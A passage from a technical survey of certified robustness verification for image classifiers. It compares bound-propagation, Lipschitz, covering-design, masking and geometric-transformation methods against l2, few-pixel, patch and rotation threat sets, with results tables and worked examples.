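The experiments are stronger evidence. The table gives certified accuracy on 200 test images. α-CROWN is CROWN with slopes optimised by gradient steps. BICCOS adds branch-and-bound and extra linear constraints, with a limit of 300 seconds. The Lipschitz column bounds how far the output can move using only the product of all the spectral norms. The last column is the accuracy left after a PGD attack, which no valid certified accuracy can exceed. The unit counts include the input values and the ten outputs.

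| Network | Units | Radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 1.5% | 38% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,598 | 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 7.5% | 20% | 39% | 49% | 55.5% |
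| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 8/255 | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On the largest network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN and 282 for BICCOS. On the smallest network, BICCOS certified more images than SDP-CROWN, and a full SDP verifier certified 53% of images, taking about 0.3 hours per image.

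Tighter intervals would not have closed the gap. Chiu and colleagues also ran a linear-programming verifier that imposes the exact l2 limit on the input and computes the tightest intervals its relaxation allows. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it took 0.6 hours per image and certified 10% of images. It still loses precision because it relaxes each ReLU separately.

The Lipschitz product keeps little information about the network beyond a ball at each layer, yet it beats the interval-based verifiers on every network in the table except the smallest. The comparison favours it, though, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a Lipschitz constant of about 1, saying the guarantees would otherwise be vacuous. The retraining lowers accuracy, and the small convolutional network classifies only 87.5% of unaltered MNIST images correctly.

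Training for a Lipschitz bound is an older way to get l2 certificates, and interval bounds can help with it. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses IBP to find units whose output cannot change near a given image, then deletes those units' rows and columns from the weight matrices before computing the spectral norms. The method also caps each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that more units stay constant. This let them remove more than 45% of rows and columns. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, they certified 54.3% with ReLUs and 60.7% with another activation, MaxMin. The ReLU figure is higher than SDP-CROWN's for CNN-A and CNN-B at a smaller radius. The networks differ, so this isn't a test of the two bounds, but training a network for its certificate probably matters at least as much as the choice of verifier.

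### Keeping the tilt of an ellipsoid

SDP-CROWN depends on the retraining because its balls grow with the product of the spectral norms. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that this product is 1.14 for the retrained small MNIST network and 1,132 for a network of the same design without such training. The second network classifies 98.5% of unaltered images correctly.

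A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. Suppose z1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and z2 = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, where x lies in the unit disc. The pair (z1, z2) then fills a tilted ellipse whose half-axes are 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc around it has radius 1.62, so it is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. (The matrix comes from the appendix to the SDP-CROWN paper, which gives the radius as 1.53. This can't be right, since z2 alone reaches 1.58.)

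The output −ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) has a true minimum of −2. A constant valid over the enclosing disc gives a lower bound of −2.14, no better than the box. An extension of SDP-CROWN that uses an axis-aligned ellipse gives −2.04.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipsoid. It gives each unit j its own penalty λ_j and uses a number σ that is at least Σ_j λ_j(z_j − ẑ_j)² for every input in the ball. In the example, penalties of 1 and 1/3 make this sum x1² + x2²/3, which is at most 1 on the ball. With σ = 1, the lower bound is exactly −2.

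The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and in a large layer, enforcing that condition exactly at every optimisation step would be too slow. The method instead uses Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues using sums along the rows, and rescales the rows to tighten the bound. This suits convolutional layers, where most entries of the matrix are zero because two input values interact only if one filter window covers both.

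The method also chooses the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN inherits them from α-CROWN, which picks them for a box. A line with a poor slope may be impossible to tighten even after the set has shrunk. Chiu and colleagues call this looseness functional loss, and they call the looseness from an oversized set geometric loss.

They tested five networks without Lipschitz training, all with fewer than 10,000 units:

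| Network | Radius | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch-and-bound | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
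| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

The Lipschitz product certified nothing on any of them. Without branch-and-bound, the new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image.

On the retrained networks, the gain over SDP-CROWN was smaller, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points. Certified accuracy on the largest network rose from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branch-and-bound. In the 2025 comparison, the full SDP verifier certified 53% of images on the fully connected MNIST network, but in the 2026 comparison, the PGD attack left only 50.5% correctly classified. If both comparisons used the same network and images, at least one of these figures is wrong.

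Chiu and colleagues used the tilted ellipsoid only for the five networks in the table, and only on the first layer, where it describes the pre-activations exactly. On the retrained networks they kept the balls from SDP-CROWN, so the gains there can't come from the tilted shape. The method also supports only ReLU networks.

### Threat sets that are not norm balls

Linear bound propagation can start from any threat set whose support function is easy to compute. The bounds may still be loose, because having such a function does not link the units inside the ReLU step. For example, Chiu and colleagues extend their formula to all l_p balls, but for p below 2 the penalty term is the same as for the l2 ball. Over the l1 ball of radius 1, the earlier function with 100 coordinates has a true minimum of −1. Constants valid over the box give a bound of −50.5, and constants valid over the l2 ball give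 −5.5. A constant made for the l1 ball would give exactly −1.

Each new shape therefore needs its own relaxation at the ReLUs, such as the convex hulls used for attackers who change only a few pixels. A Euclidean ball is a reasonable fallback when no such relaxation exists. In the earlier Wasserstein example, with a three-by-three averaging filter on a 32-by-32 image, the attack that changes six units by B/9 each produces a change of length 0.27B. No attack with the same budget produces a longer one, so a Euclidean ball of radius 0.27B contains every change the attacker can make to that layer. The box of exact first-layer intervals extends to 3.6B, thirteen times as far. SDP-CROWN could continue from the Euclidean ball, but no test of this combination appears to have been published.

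## Changing a few pixels or one patch

An attacker who can set a few pixels to any value can push any single pixel to either end of its range. The bounding box of this threat set therefore contains every possible image, which makes it useless however few pixels the attacker may change. But once we fix which pixels change, the set of possible images is exactly a box, so a verifier can split the threat set into boxes and check each one. It can also start its intervals at the first layer, as with Wasserstein and Euclidean balls.

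### Counting changed pixels

The few-pixel threat set of radius t contains every image that differs from the original in at most t pixels, each of which may take any value from 0 to 1. Researchers call it the l0 ball and write ‖δ‖_0 for the number of non-zero entries in a change δ. This count is not a norm, because it stays the same when δ is doubled, whereas a norm would double.

Norm balls are also convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their members, but the l0 ball is not. With t = 1, one member may differ from the original in the first pixel and another in the second, but the image halfway between them differs in both.

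Even an attacker who can change only one pixel (t = 1) can choose any pixel and make it black or white, so every pixel's interval is [0, 1] and the bounding box contains every possible image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that a network can't be robust over this box because it doesn't give every image the same label.

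The range of a first-layer unit is easy to compute. Let w be the unit's weights and x the original image. Changing pixel i can raise the unit by at most

g_i = w_i(1 − x_i) if w_i is positive, or |w_i|·x_i if w_i is negative.

The attacker's best choice is the t pixels with the largest gains, so the unit's exact upper limit is its original value plus the sum of the t largest g_i. Replacing w with −w gives the lower limit. In a colour image, a pixel's gain is the sum of the gains of its three colour values.

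Suppose all 784 pixels of an image are at 0.5 and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one pixel can then raise the unit by at most 0.025. The bounding box lets all the pixels change at once, so it allows an increase of 784 × 0.025 = 19.6. An attacker who can change only t = 3 pixels can raise the unit by at most 0.075.

### IBP from the first layer

Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks with IBP starting from such first-layer ranges in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020). Their formula is looser because it adds up the t largest absolute weights as if every pixel could move by a full 1 in either direction, which gives 0.15 instead of 0.075 in the example. They compared the results with random ablation, a voting defence by Levine and Feizi that hides random pixels. The table gives certified accuracy.

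| Changed pixels | MNIST, IBP | MNIST, random ablation | CIFAR-10, IBP | CIFAR-10, random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

On MNIST, IBP certifies most images against arbitrary changes to any ten pixels, even though the bounding box for changing just one pixel contains every possible image. Starting the intervals at the first layer's outputs instead of at the input therefore works in practice for a threat set that isn't a norm ball.

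The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. The IBP networks classify only 37% to 48% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.3% for random ablation. The comparison may favour IBP, because the formula as written counts single colour values, and changing one colour pixel can change three of them. But the IBP networks are small and fully connected, while random ablation uses a much larger ResNet-18. Chiang and colleagues call their few-pixel results preliminary.

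The fully connected design helps because each first-layer unit takes the whole image as input. If the attacker can change t pixels, a unit that averages m pixels changes by at most t/m. With t = 10, this is 0.013 for a unit that averages a whole MNIST image. If the unit averages only a three-by-three patch, the attacker can change all nine pixels, so the unit's interval is [0, 1]. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first filters of their convolutional networks from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11 pixels to tighten the intervals, but certified accuracy was still much lower than for fully connected networks, at 75.9% compared with 90.8% on MNIST and 13.8% compared with 25.6% on CIFAR-10.

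### The convex hull of the l0 ball

Linear bound propagation needs only the largest value of a linear function over the threat set, which the sum of the t largest gains provides. The threat set's lack of convexity doesn't loosen the bound at this step, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work out the shape of this hull. For each pixel, they measure the change as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. A pixel at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2, so a rise to 0.9 is a share of one half. It can fall by at most 0.8, so a fall to 0.6 is a share of one quarter. The hull consists of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 whose shares add up to at most t.

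Every image with at most t changed pixels meets this condition, since no share exceeds 1. To see that the hull is no smaller, consider the corners of the region, the points that don't lie midway between two others:

- If two pixels had shares strictly between 0 and 1, we could shift a little from either one to the other. The image would lie midway between the two results, so it isn't a corner.
- If only one pixel had such a share, the total wouldn't be a whole number and would be below t. The share could then move slightly up or down, so again the image isn't a corner.

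At each corner, every share is 0 or 1 and at most t pixels have changed. All the corners are therefore in the l0 ball, so the region they span is the ball's convex hull.

Without the limits on pixel values, the condition on shares describes an l1 ball stretched by a different amount in each direction. For large images, this ball has almost the same volume as the hull. With 784 pixels and t = 3, the volume formulas of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen imply that the ball's volume exceeds the hull's by less than one part in 10^135.

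The stretched ball gives much worse bounds because it lets the attacker spend the whole budget on one pixel and push it far beyond white. A linear function's maximum over the ball is therefore t times the largest gain, instead of the sum of the t largest gains. The ball looks like a good substitute because the extra region consists of long spikes that contain almost no volume, but a linear function reaches its maximum at the tip of a spike.

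In the paper's worked example, the attacker may change two of three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, which lie between −1 and 1 and have original values −0.3, 0 and 0.65. A first-layer unit computes 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 7·x3, which is 3.95 on the original input. Changing only x1, x2 or x3 can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

| Set | How far the unit can fall | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 = 15.95 | −12 |
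| Stretched l1 ball | 2 × 11.55 = 23.1 | −19.15 |
| l0 ball or its hull | 3 + 11.55 = 14.55 | −10.6 |

The goal in the example is to prove that the network's output is never negative. The hull proves this with a lower bound of 0.05. The box fails because its lower bound is −1, and the stretched ball fails too. In tests where the attacker could change only pixels from a random subset of up to 200, the stretched ball did worse than the box once t exceeded 4.

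Chiang et al. and Xu et al. had already used the sum of the largest gains for greyscale images in 2020. The 2025 work extends it to colour images and other input ranges, and the result about the hull shows that no convex description of the input could give a better maximum for a linear function. The same formula applies to an attacker who replaces up to t words in a text.

The new bound still loses a lot of precision at the ReLUs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran it on its own with t = 1 on eight networks. On a fully connected MNIST network, it certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had proved robust. On three smaller convolutional MNIST networks, it certified 36 of 95, 57 of 93 and 43 of 94. It certified none on the largest MNIST network, two networks for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) or the CIFAR-10 network.

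The three-by-three averaging filter, which has 676 positions in an MNIST image, suggests why. If the image is black, changing one pixel can raise any one of the 676 units by up to 1/9. Interval bounds are computed separately for each unit, so they include the case where all the units rise at once, by a total of about 75. But a single pixel lies under at most nine positions of the filter, so the true total is at most 1.

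### Covering the ball with many boxes

Fixing in advance which pixels can change avoids much of this loss. If the attacker may change only pixels 5 and 90, those two have the interval [0, 1], and every other pixel has a single value. The threat set is then a box, and most first-layer units of a convolutional network don't change at all. The l0 ball is the union of all such boxes, so a verifier can certify the ball by certifying every box. Verifiers for rotations similarly split a range of angles.

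The difficulty is the number of boxes. An MNIST image has 784 for t = 1, 306,936 for t = 2, and about 2.4 trillion for t = 5.

A verifier can check fewer boxes if each one frees more pixels. For t = 2, it can divide the image into eight groups of 98 pixels. Any two pixels lie in at most two groups, so the 28 pairs of groups cover every possible attack. The verifier then checks 28 boxes with 196 free pixels each instead of 306,936 boxes with two. For t = 5, 49 groups of 16 pixels give about 1.9 million boxes with 80 free pixels each.

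Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design, and they know better ones than these simple groupings. A covering needs fewer boxes if they are larger, but a verifier is less likely to certify each one. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which chooses among candidate coverings by predicting their box sizes without constructing the coverings. If the verifier can't certify a box, CoVerD covers it with smaller ones. If it can't certify a box with only t free pixels, CoVerD uses an exact solver. CoVerD can therefore decide every case given enough time, but it sometimes needs a million calls to the underlying verifier.

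Summing the largest gains also helps here. A box with 80 free pixels lets all 80 change at once, although the attacker may change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced each box with the l0 ball inside it, so their verifier, CoVerD, could certify larger sets of pixels and needed fewer sets. On the hardest tests for each network, this made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These tests used eight GPUs and allowed five hours per image. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions settled within minutes.

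*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the ball more flexibly. Each case specifies a set of pixels and the minimum number of them that the attacker must change. For example, the verifier can first try to certify the whole ball for t = 5. If that fails, it checks 784 cases, one for each pixel that may be among the five changed. For each first-layer unit, the bound is then that pixel's gain plus the four largest gains elsewhere. The chosen pixel has little influence on most units, so most of the intervals shrink. The verifier can settle a case at this stage without listing the other four pixels.

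Covering designs can also be used for the same cases. FocusBranch tests a sample of cases first, estimates how long each plan would take, and chooses the fastest. The table shows how many images each verifier certified at five pixels within 1,800 seconds. It covers eleven networks with 100 images each and leaves out images with a known attack.

| Verifier | Fully connected, of 421 | Convolutional, of 319 | All, of 740 |
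|---|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| CoVerD with largest gains | 179 | 196 | 375 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |

Part of this lead comes from faster computation, because FocusBranch processes many cases at once on a GPU and the improved CoVerD can't. Deng and colleagues attribute the gain on convolutional networks mainly to this. They also disabled each kind of split separately on one network. The full method certified 61 of 70 images there, compared with 49 and 56 for the two reduced versions.

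Larger inputs remain hard to verify. Deng and colleagues tested only one CIFAR-10 network, on ten images, allowing changes to three pixels. The verifier certified four of the five images that had no known attack. Three colour pixels contain nine input values, and the linear bounds were so loose that the verifier relied heavily on the exact solver.

A better verifier also can't make a fragile network robust. At six pixels, FocusBranch certified 345 of the 900 image tests on its nine main MNIST networks, or 38%. In all but 554 tests, the network misclassified the original image or a known attack succeeded, so even a perfect verifier could have certified at most 62%. Chiang and colleagues report 86.8% at ten pixels with IBP, a much looser bound, on a network trained for it. The networks and test sets differ, but training again seems to matter at least as much as the verifier.

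### Patches: one box per position

A patch attacker may change every pixel inside a small square and place it anywhere in the image. This models a sticker on a real object better than scattered pixels do. Earlier defences tried to find and suppress suspicious patches before classification. Chiang and colleagues tested two of them on ImageNet against an attacker who knew about this step. With patches of 42 by 42 pixels in the corners of the image, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% for one defence and from 56% to 13% for the other.

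The patch can be placed over any pixel, so a single box around all attacks is the whole image space. But for any one position, the threat set is exactly a box in which pixels under the patch range over [0, 1] and all others stay fixed. An m-by-m image has (m − n + 1)² positions for an n-by-n patch, so a 28-by-28 MNIST image has 24² = 576 boxes for a 5-by-5 patch and 729 for a 2-by-2 patch. If the attacker could instead choose any four pixels, there would be 15.6 billion boxes.

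Chiang and colleagues ran IBP once for each patch position and took the smallest guaranteed margin over each rival class across all positions. The image is certified if all these margins are positive. This method represents the attack exactly, so the bounds are loose only because of IBP's later layers.

Doing this at every training step takes a lot of computation, so they also trained on a few positions per image. One version picked these at random, and another used a second network to predict which would give the worst margins. The loss on a few positions is no longer a provable upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because the final check covers every position. The table gives certified accuracy for each training method, and the training time for the most difficult task.

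| Positions per image in training | MNIST, 2×2 | MNIST, 5×5 | CIFAR-10, 2×2 | CIFAR-10, 5×5 | GPU hours, CIFAR-10, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.5% | 60.4% | 39.9% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 10, predicted | 88.9% | 53.1% | 36.0% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 10, random | 87.7% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 1, random | 82.9% | 24.1% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |

Training on fewer positions lowers certified accuracy for the same network, but the time saved can be used to train a larger one. A larger CIFAR-10 network, trained on a subset of positions, reached 51.9% certified accuracy for 2-by-2 patches and 30.3% for 5-by-5 patches. Training it on all positions would have taken almost 15 days. IBP training also greatly lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to 65.8% and 47.8% respectively.

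Chiang and colleagues also tried to save training time by merging the first-layer intervals of 16 neighbouring patch positions into one set before propagating them further, but this worked less well. On one MNIST network, certified accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 89.9% for small patches, but from 59.7% to 38.3% for 5-by-5 patches. Training time fell by less than 40% in both cases. The merged intervals allow changes from different patch positions at the same time, which no attacker can make.

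The certificates also depend on the patch's shape. A certificate for a 5-by-5 square covers any shape that fits inside it, but not a line of 25 pixels, which is too long. For networks trained on squares, switching the test from squares to lines with the same number of pixels lowered certified accuracy from 59.7% to 32.4% on MNIST, but only from 30.3% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10.

They considered their method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The usual ImageNet test uses 224 by 224 pixel images and a 32 by 32 patch, which covers about 2% of the image. The patch can be in 193² = 37,249 positions, and each requires its own interval computation through a large network.

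### Voting on pieces of the image

Later defences avoid computing bounds on the network's units. Some classify many small pieces of the image separately and take a vote. They rely on a patch touching only some of the pieces.

For example, suppose the network classifies vertical bands 19 pixels wide, with one starting at each of the 224 columns and bands wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. In the worst case, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winner to a rival, which reduces the winner's lead by 100. The patch therefore cannot change the result if the lead is greater than 100. The vote is like the one in randomised smoothing, but it uses every band instead of a random sample, so the certificate has no chance of error.

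Voting defences have lower accuracy on unaltered images because the network processes only a small part of the image at a time. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three that classify between 69.3% and 71.4% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, with certified accuracies between 38.3% and 41.4% for the 32-by-32 patch.

### Hiding the patch with masks

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that works with any classifier and masks parts of the image while keeping most of it visible. For every possible patch position, at least one mask must cover the patch completely. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as p + s − 1 pixels, where the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart.

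If the patch is 32 pixels wide and the masks are spaced 33 pixels apart, each mask is 64 pixels wide. Six mask positions along each side of a 224-pixel image are enough, so 36 masks cover all 37,249 patch positions. A verifier using IBP could also cover these positions with 36 larger boxes, but each box would let the attacker set 4,096 pixels freely. A masked region has a fixed value, so the classifier can run normally on the masked image.

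The defence classifies an image in two rounds:

1. It applies each mask separately. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked copy whose answer differs from the majority and applies every mask to it as a second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

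The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks this means 666 runs of the network, counting each mask paired with itself.

This is enough because at least one mask, M, hides the attacker's patch. The attacked and clean images are identical under M, so at least one first-round answer is correct. If all the answers agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, any copy with a wrong answer fails the second round, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct answer. The copy under M passes, because the certificate has already checked every pair of masks that includes M. So if the correct answer is in the minority, the second round returns it. If it is in the majority, every dissenting copy is wrong and fails, so the defence returns the majority answer.

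As with randomised smoothing, the certificate covers the whole procedure, not the network alone. The defender also has to know the largest patch size in advance, because the proof fails if the patch doesn't fit under a mask.

*PatchCleanser* reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, *PatchCURE*, a more efficient masking defence, reached 53.4% certified accuracy and 81.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

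*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists a certified accuracy of 89.1% on CIFAR-10 for double masking against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The 5-by-5 patch covers the same share, and the best IBP network certified 30.3% of images against it. The masking defence could use a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet, whereas IBP has to carry its bounds through every layer. The comparison therefore reflects the difference in networks as well as in proof methods, but being able to use an ordinary large classifier is the main advantage of masking.

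### Recent claims and remaining limits

Lyu, Lin and colleagues claim 75.5% certified accuracy against the 2% patch on ImageNet with a single round of masks, the highest recent figure. Their theorems prove that every possible patch is hidden by at least k masks, but not that the final vote then returns the correct answer. The voting rule accepts a class that appears exactly k times and otherwise follows the majority.

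Suppose 6 of 100 masks hide the patch, and k = 6. If the attacker makes the model predict the same wrong class on 93 of the other 94 masked copies, that class has 93 votes and the correct class has seven. Neither has exactly six, so the rule returns the wrong class. The published argument doesn't rule this out, so the 75.5% isn't as well supported as the results for double masking. The paper lists 64.9% for the strongest earlier transformer-based defence, MSGreedyCutout.

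The classifier's training matters for masks as well. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looked for better ways to train classifiers for double masking, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports a large effect on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. Double masking certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images for two normally trained networks, which often misclassified masked signs. After mask-aware training, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. These figures come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting.

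Some applications can accept a weaker guarantee, that the correct class stays among the network's k highest-ranked answers. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) uses a voting defence to certify this for between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples, even at a patch size of 96 pixels.

Double masking is also limited in use because its certificate depends on a test of the clean image, and the system may receive an image that already carries a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch has changed the network's answer on a certified image, the patched image always fails the test. It fails because some mask hides the patch and restores the original answer, which differs from the network's answer on the unmasked image. The defence still returns the correct class, but the user has no proof that it is correct.

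Zhou and colleagues' defence, MRCert, applies up to four masks at once to tell clean images from patched ones. On ImageNet with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it can certify both the clean image and every patched version for 38.7% of test images, compared with 30.5% for a voting defence. At 32 by 32 pixels, the figures fall to 15.6% and 12.1%. In a test with real attacks using the smaller patch, MRCert returned the correct class with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the attack had fooled the undefended network, while *PatchCURE* could certify none of them.

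## Rotations and smooth deformations of an image

An attacker who rotates an image chooses one number, the angle. All the pixel values change together as the angle changes, so the threat set is a curve in pixel space. Shifting an image takes two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, and gives a curved surface. The bounding box ignores the link between pixels, so it includes images in which each pixel has rotated by a different angle. A verifier can recover most of the link by splitting the range of angles and giving each piece its own box, as it does for each position of a patch. A box describes a patch at a fixed position exactly but only approximates a range of angles, so the verifier needs either very narrow pieces or a more accurate description than a box.

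### One pixel near an edge

To compute a rotated image, software takes each pixel of the new image and rotates its position backwards to find its source in the original. The source usually lies between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of their values. If the source is at (u, v), the original pixel in column m and row n has the weight

max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|).

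The source moves along an arc as the angle changes. For a pixel ten pixels from the centre, a 30° rotation moves the source by 5.2 pixels, which is enough to cross most strokes of a handwritten digit. Over this range, the interval is close to [0, 1] for any pixel whose arc passes through both a stroke and the background.

Suppose an image is black from its middle row down and white above. Pixels A and B lie on the middle row, ten and nine pixels to the right of the centre. A rotation by θ in one direction raises their sources by 10·sin θ and 9·sin θ, and each pixel's value equals this height until its source reaches the first white row. Rotating the other way leaves both pixels black. The table gives the tightest interval for each pixel and the range of A − B, which a first-layer unit might compute.

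| Range of angles | A | B | A − B, from the intervals | A − B, true range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6° to 6° | [0, 1] | [0, 0.94] | [−0.94, 1] | [0, 0.10] |
| 2° to 3° | [0.35, 0.52] | [0.31, 0.47] | [−0.12, 0.21] | [0.035, 0.052] |
| 2° to 2.1° | [0.349, 0.366] | [0.314, 0.330] | [0.019, 0.052] | [0.035, 0.037] |

Before splitting, the interval for A is vacuous. With pieces of 1° it is at most 0.17 wide, and with pieces of 0.1° at most 0.017. On the two narrow pieces in the table, the interval for A − B is 19 times too wide, and finer pieces would not improve this ratio. But the width shrinks towards zero, and a certificate only needs the error to be smaller than the network's margin. Fine enough pieces will therefore certify any network that gives the correct answer with some margin at every angle, although the number of pieces may be very large.

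### The interval certificate, step by step

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier that relies entirely on splitting. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) works as follows:

1. Split the range of angles into pieces.
2. For one piece, compute an interval for the coordinates of each pixel's source.
3. Turn these into an interval for each interpolation weight, multiply the weights by the original pixel values, and add up the products. The result is an interval for each pixel of the rotated image.
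4. Run IBP on these intervals.
5. Repeat this for every piece. The image is certified if the correct class wins on all of them.

The third step loses precision even before the network begins. For example, in a uniformly white area ten pixels to the right of the centre, every copy rotated by between 2° and 3° is white. But the weight of the lower row lies in [0.48, 0.65] and that of the upper row in [0.35, 0.52], and adding them as separate intervals gives about [0.83, 1.17], although the true sum is always 1. Narrower pieces reduce this error too.

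FGV is fast because the source coordinates and the weights depend on the angles and the image size but not on the pixel values. The verifier computes them once per piece and reuses them for a whole batch of images. It also skips the zero weights, which typically make up more than 99% of all weights.

### Straight lines that depend on the angle

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead improved the description of each piece. Their system, DeepG, bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the angle. Because these bounds all depend on the same angle, they preserve the link between pixels.

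In the example, 10·sin θ is so close to a straight line between 0° and 5° that two lines can enclose A with a gap of less than 0.001, and the same is true of B. Subtracting the lines gives A − B a range of about [0, 0.09], which is nearly exact, whereas intervals over the same 5° give [−0.78, 0.87]. Linear bound propagation can use such lines by replacing each pixel in its final bound with that pixel's line. The bound is then a linear function of the angle, so its extreme values lie at the two ends of the piece.

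To find a lower line for one pixel, DeepG goes through three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at some random angles, and use a small linear programme to find the line that lies below all these samples and as close to them as possible on average.
2. Bound how far this line rises above the true curve at angles it has not sampled. On a short range, a function can't exceed its value at the midpoint by more than its greatest slope times half the length of the range. DeepG keeps dividing the ranges until this bound is within a chosen tolerance of the true maximum.
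3. Lower the line by that amount.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of an MNIST digit and rotations from 0° to 45°. At the five sampled angles, between 0.1 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. The best line under the samples is 1.07 − 0.90θ. The search finds that this line exceeds the curve by up to 0.08 at other angles, with a tolerance of 0.02. Subtracting both amounts gives the valid lower bound, 0.97 − 0.90θ.

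DeepG benefits from treating the whole transformation as one function. The paper tested linear bounds on each addition and multiplication inside the transformation. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, these bounds certified 14% of images, compared with none for intervals and 90% for DeepG.

The same kind of search could find the range of a first-layer unit, since the unit's value also depends only on the rotation angle. For A − B, the search would return the true range, and IBP could continue from there. This is the rotation version of starting the intervals at the first layer, and it appears that no one has published a test of it.

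### Precise bounds or a trained network

The table compares the two approaches by certified accuracy. The pixel-interval and DeepG columns use the same network, pieces and verifier, and cover 100 test images. The verifier is DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation similar to CROWN, and the network was trained on PGD examples and randomly transformed images. Balunović and colleagues report percentages of the correctly classified images, which are converted here to percentages of all images. The last column gives Yang and colleagues' results on all 10,000 test images, using intervals, many more pieces and a network trained for the purpose. A shear slants the image by moving each row sideways in proportion to its height in the image.

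| Attack | Pixel intervals | DeepG | FGV with certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by ±30° | 7% | 86% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 34% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by ±10° | 21% | 65% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 0% | 39% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 0% | 43% | 42.3% |

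On the same 100 images that DeepG used, FGV certified 65% for the CIFAR-10 rotation and 49% for the last task. So the method with the looser bound does at least as well on every task once the network is trained for it. The trained network also classifies unaltered images well, with 80.5% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 rotation, compared with 71.2% for the network that DeepG certified.

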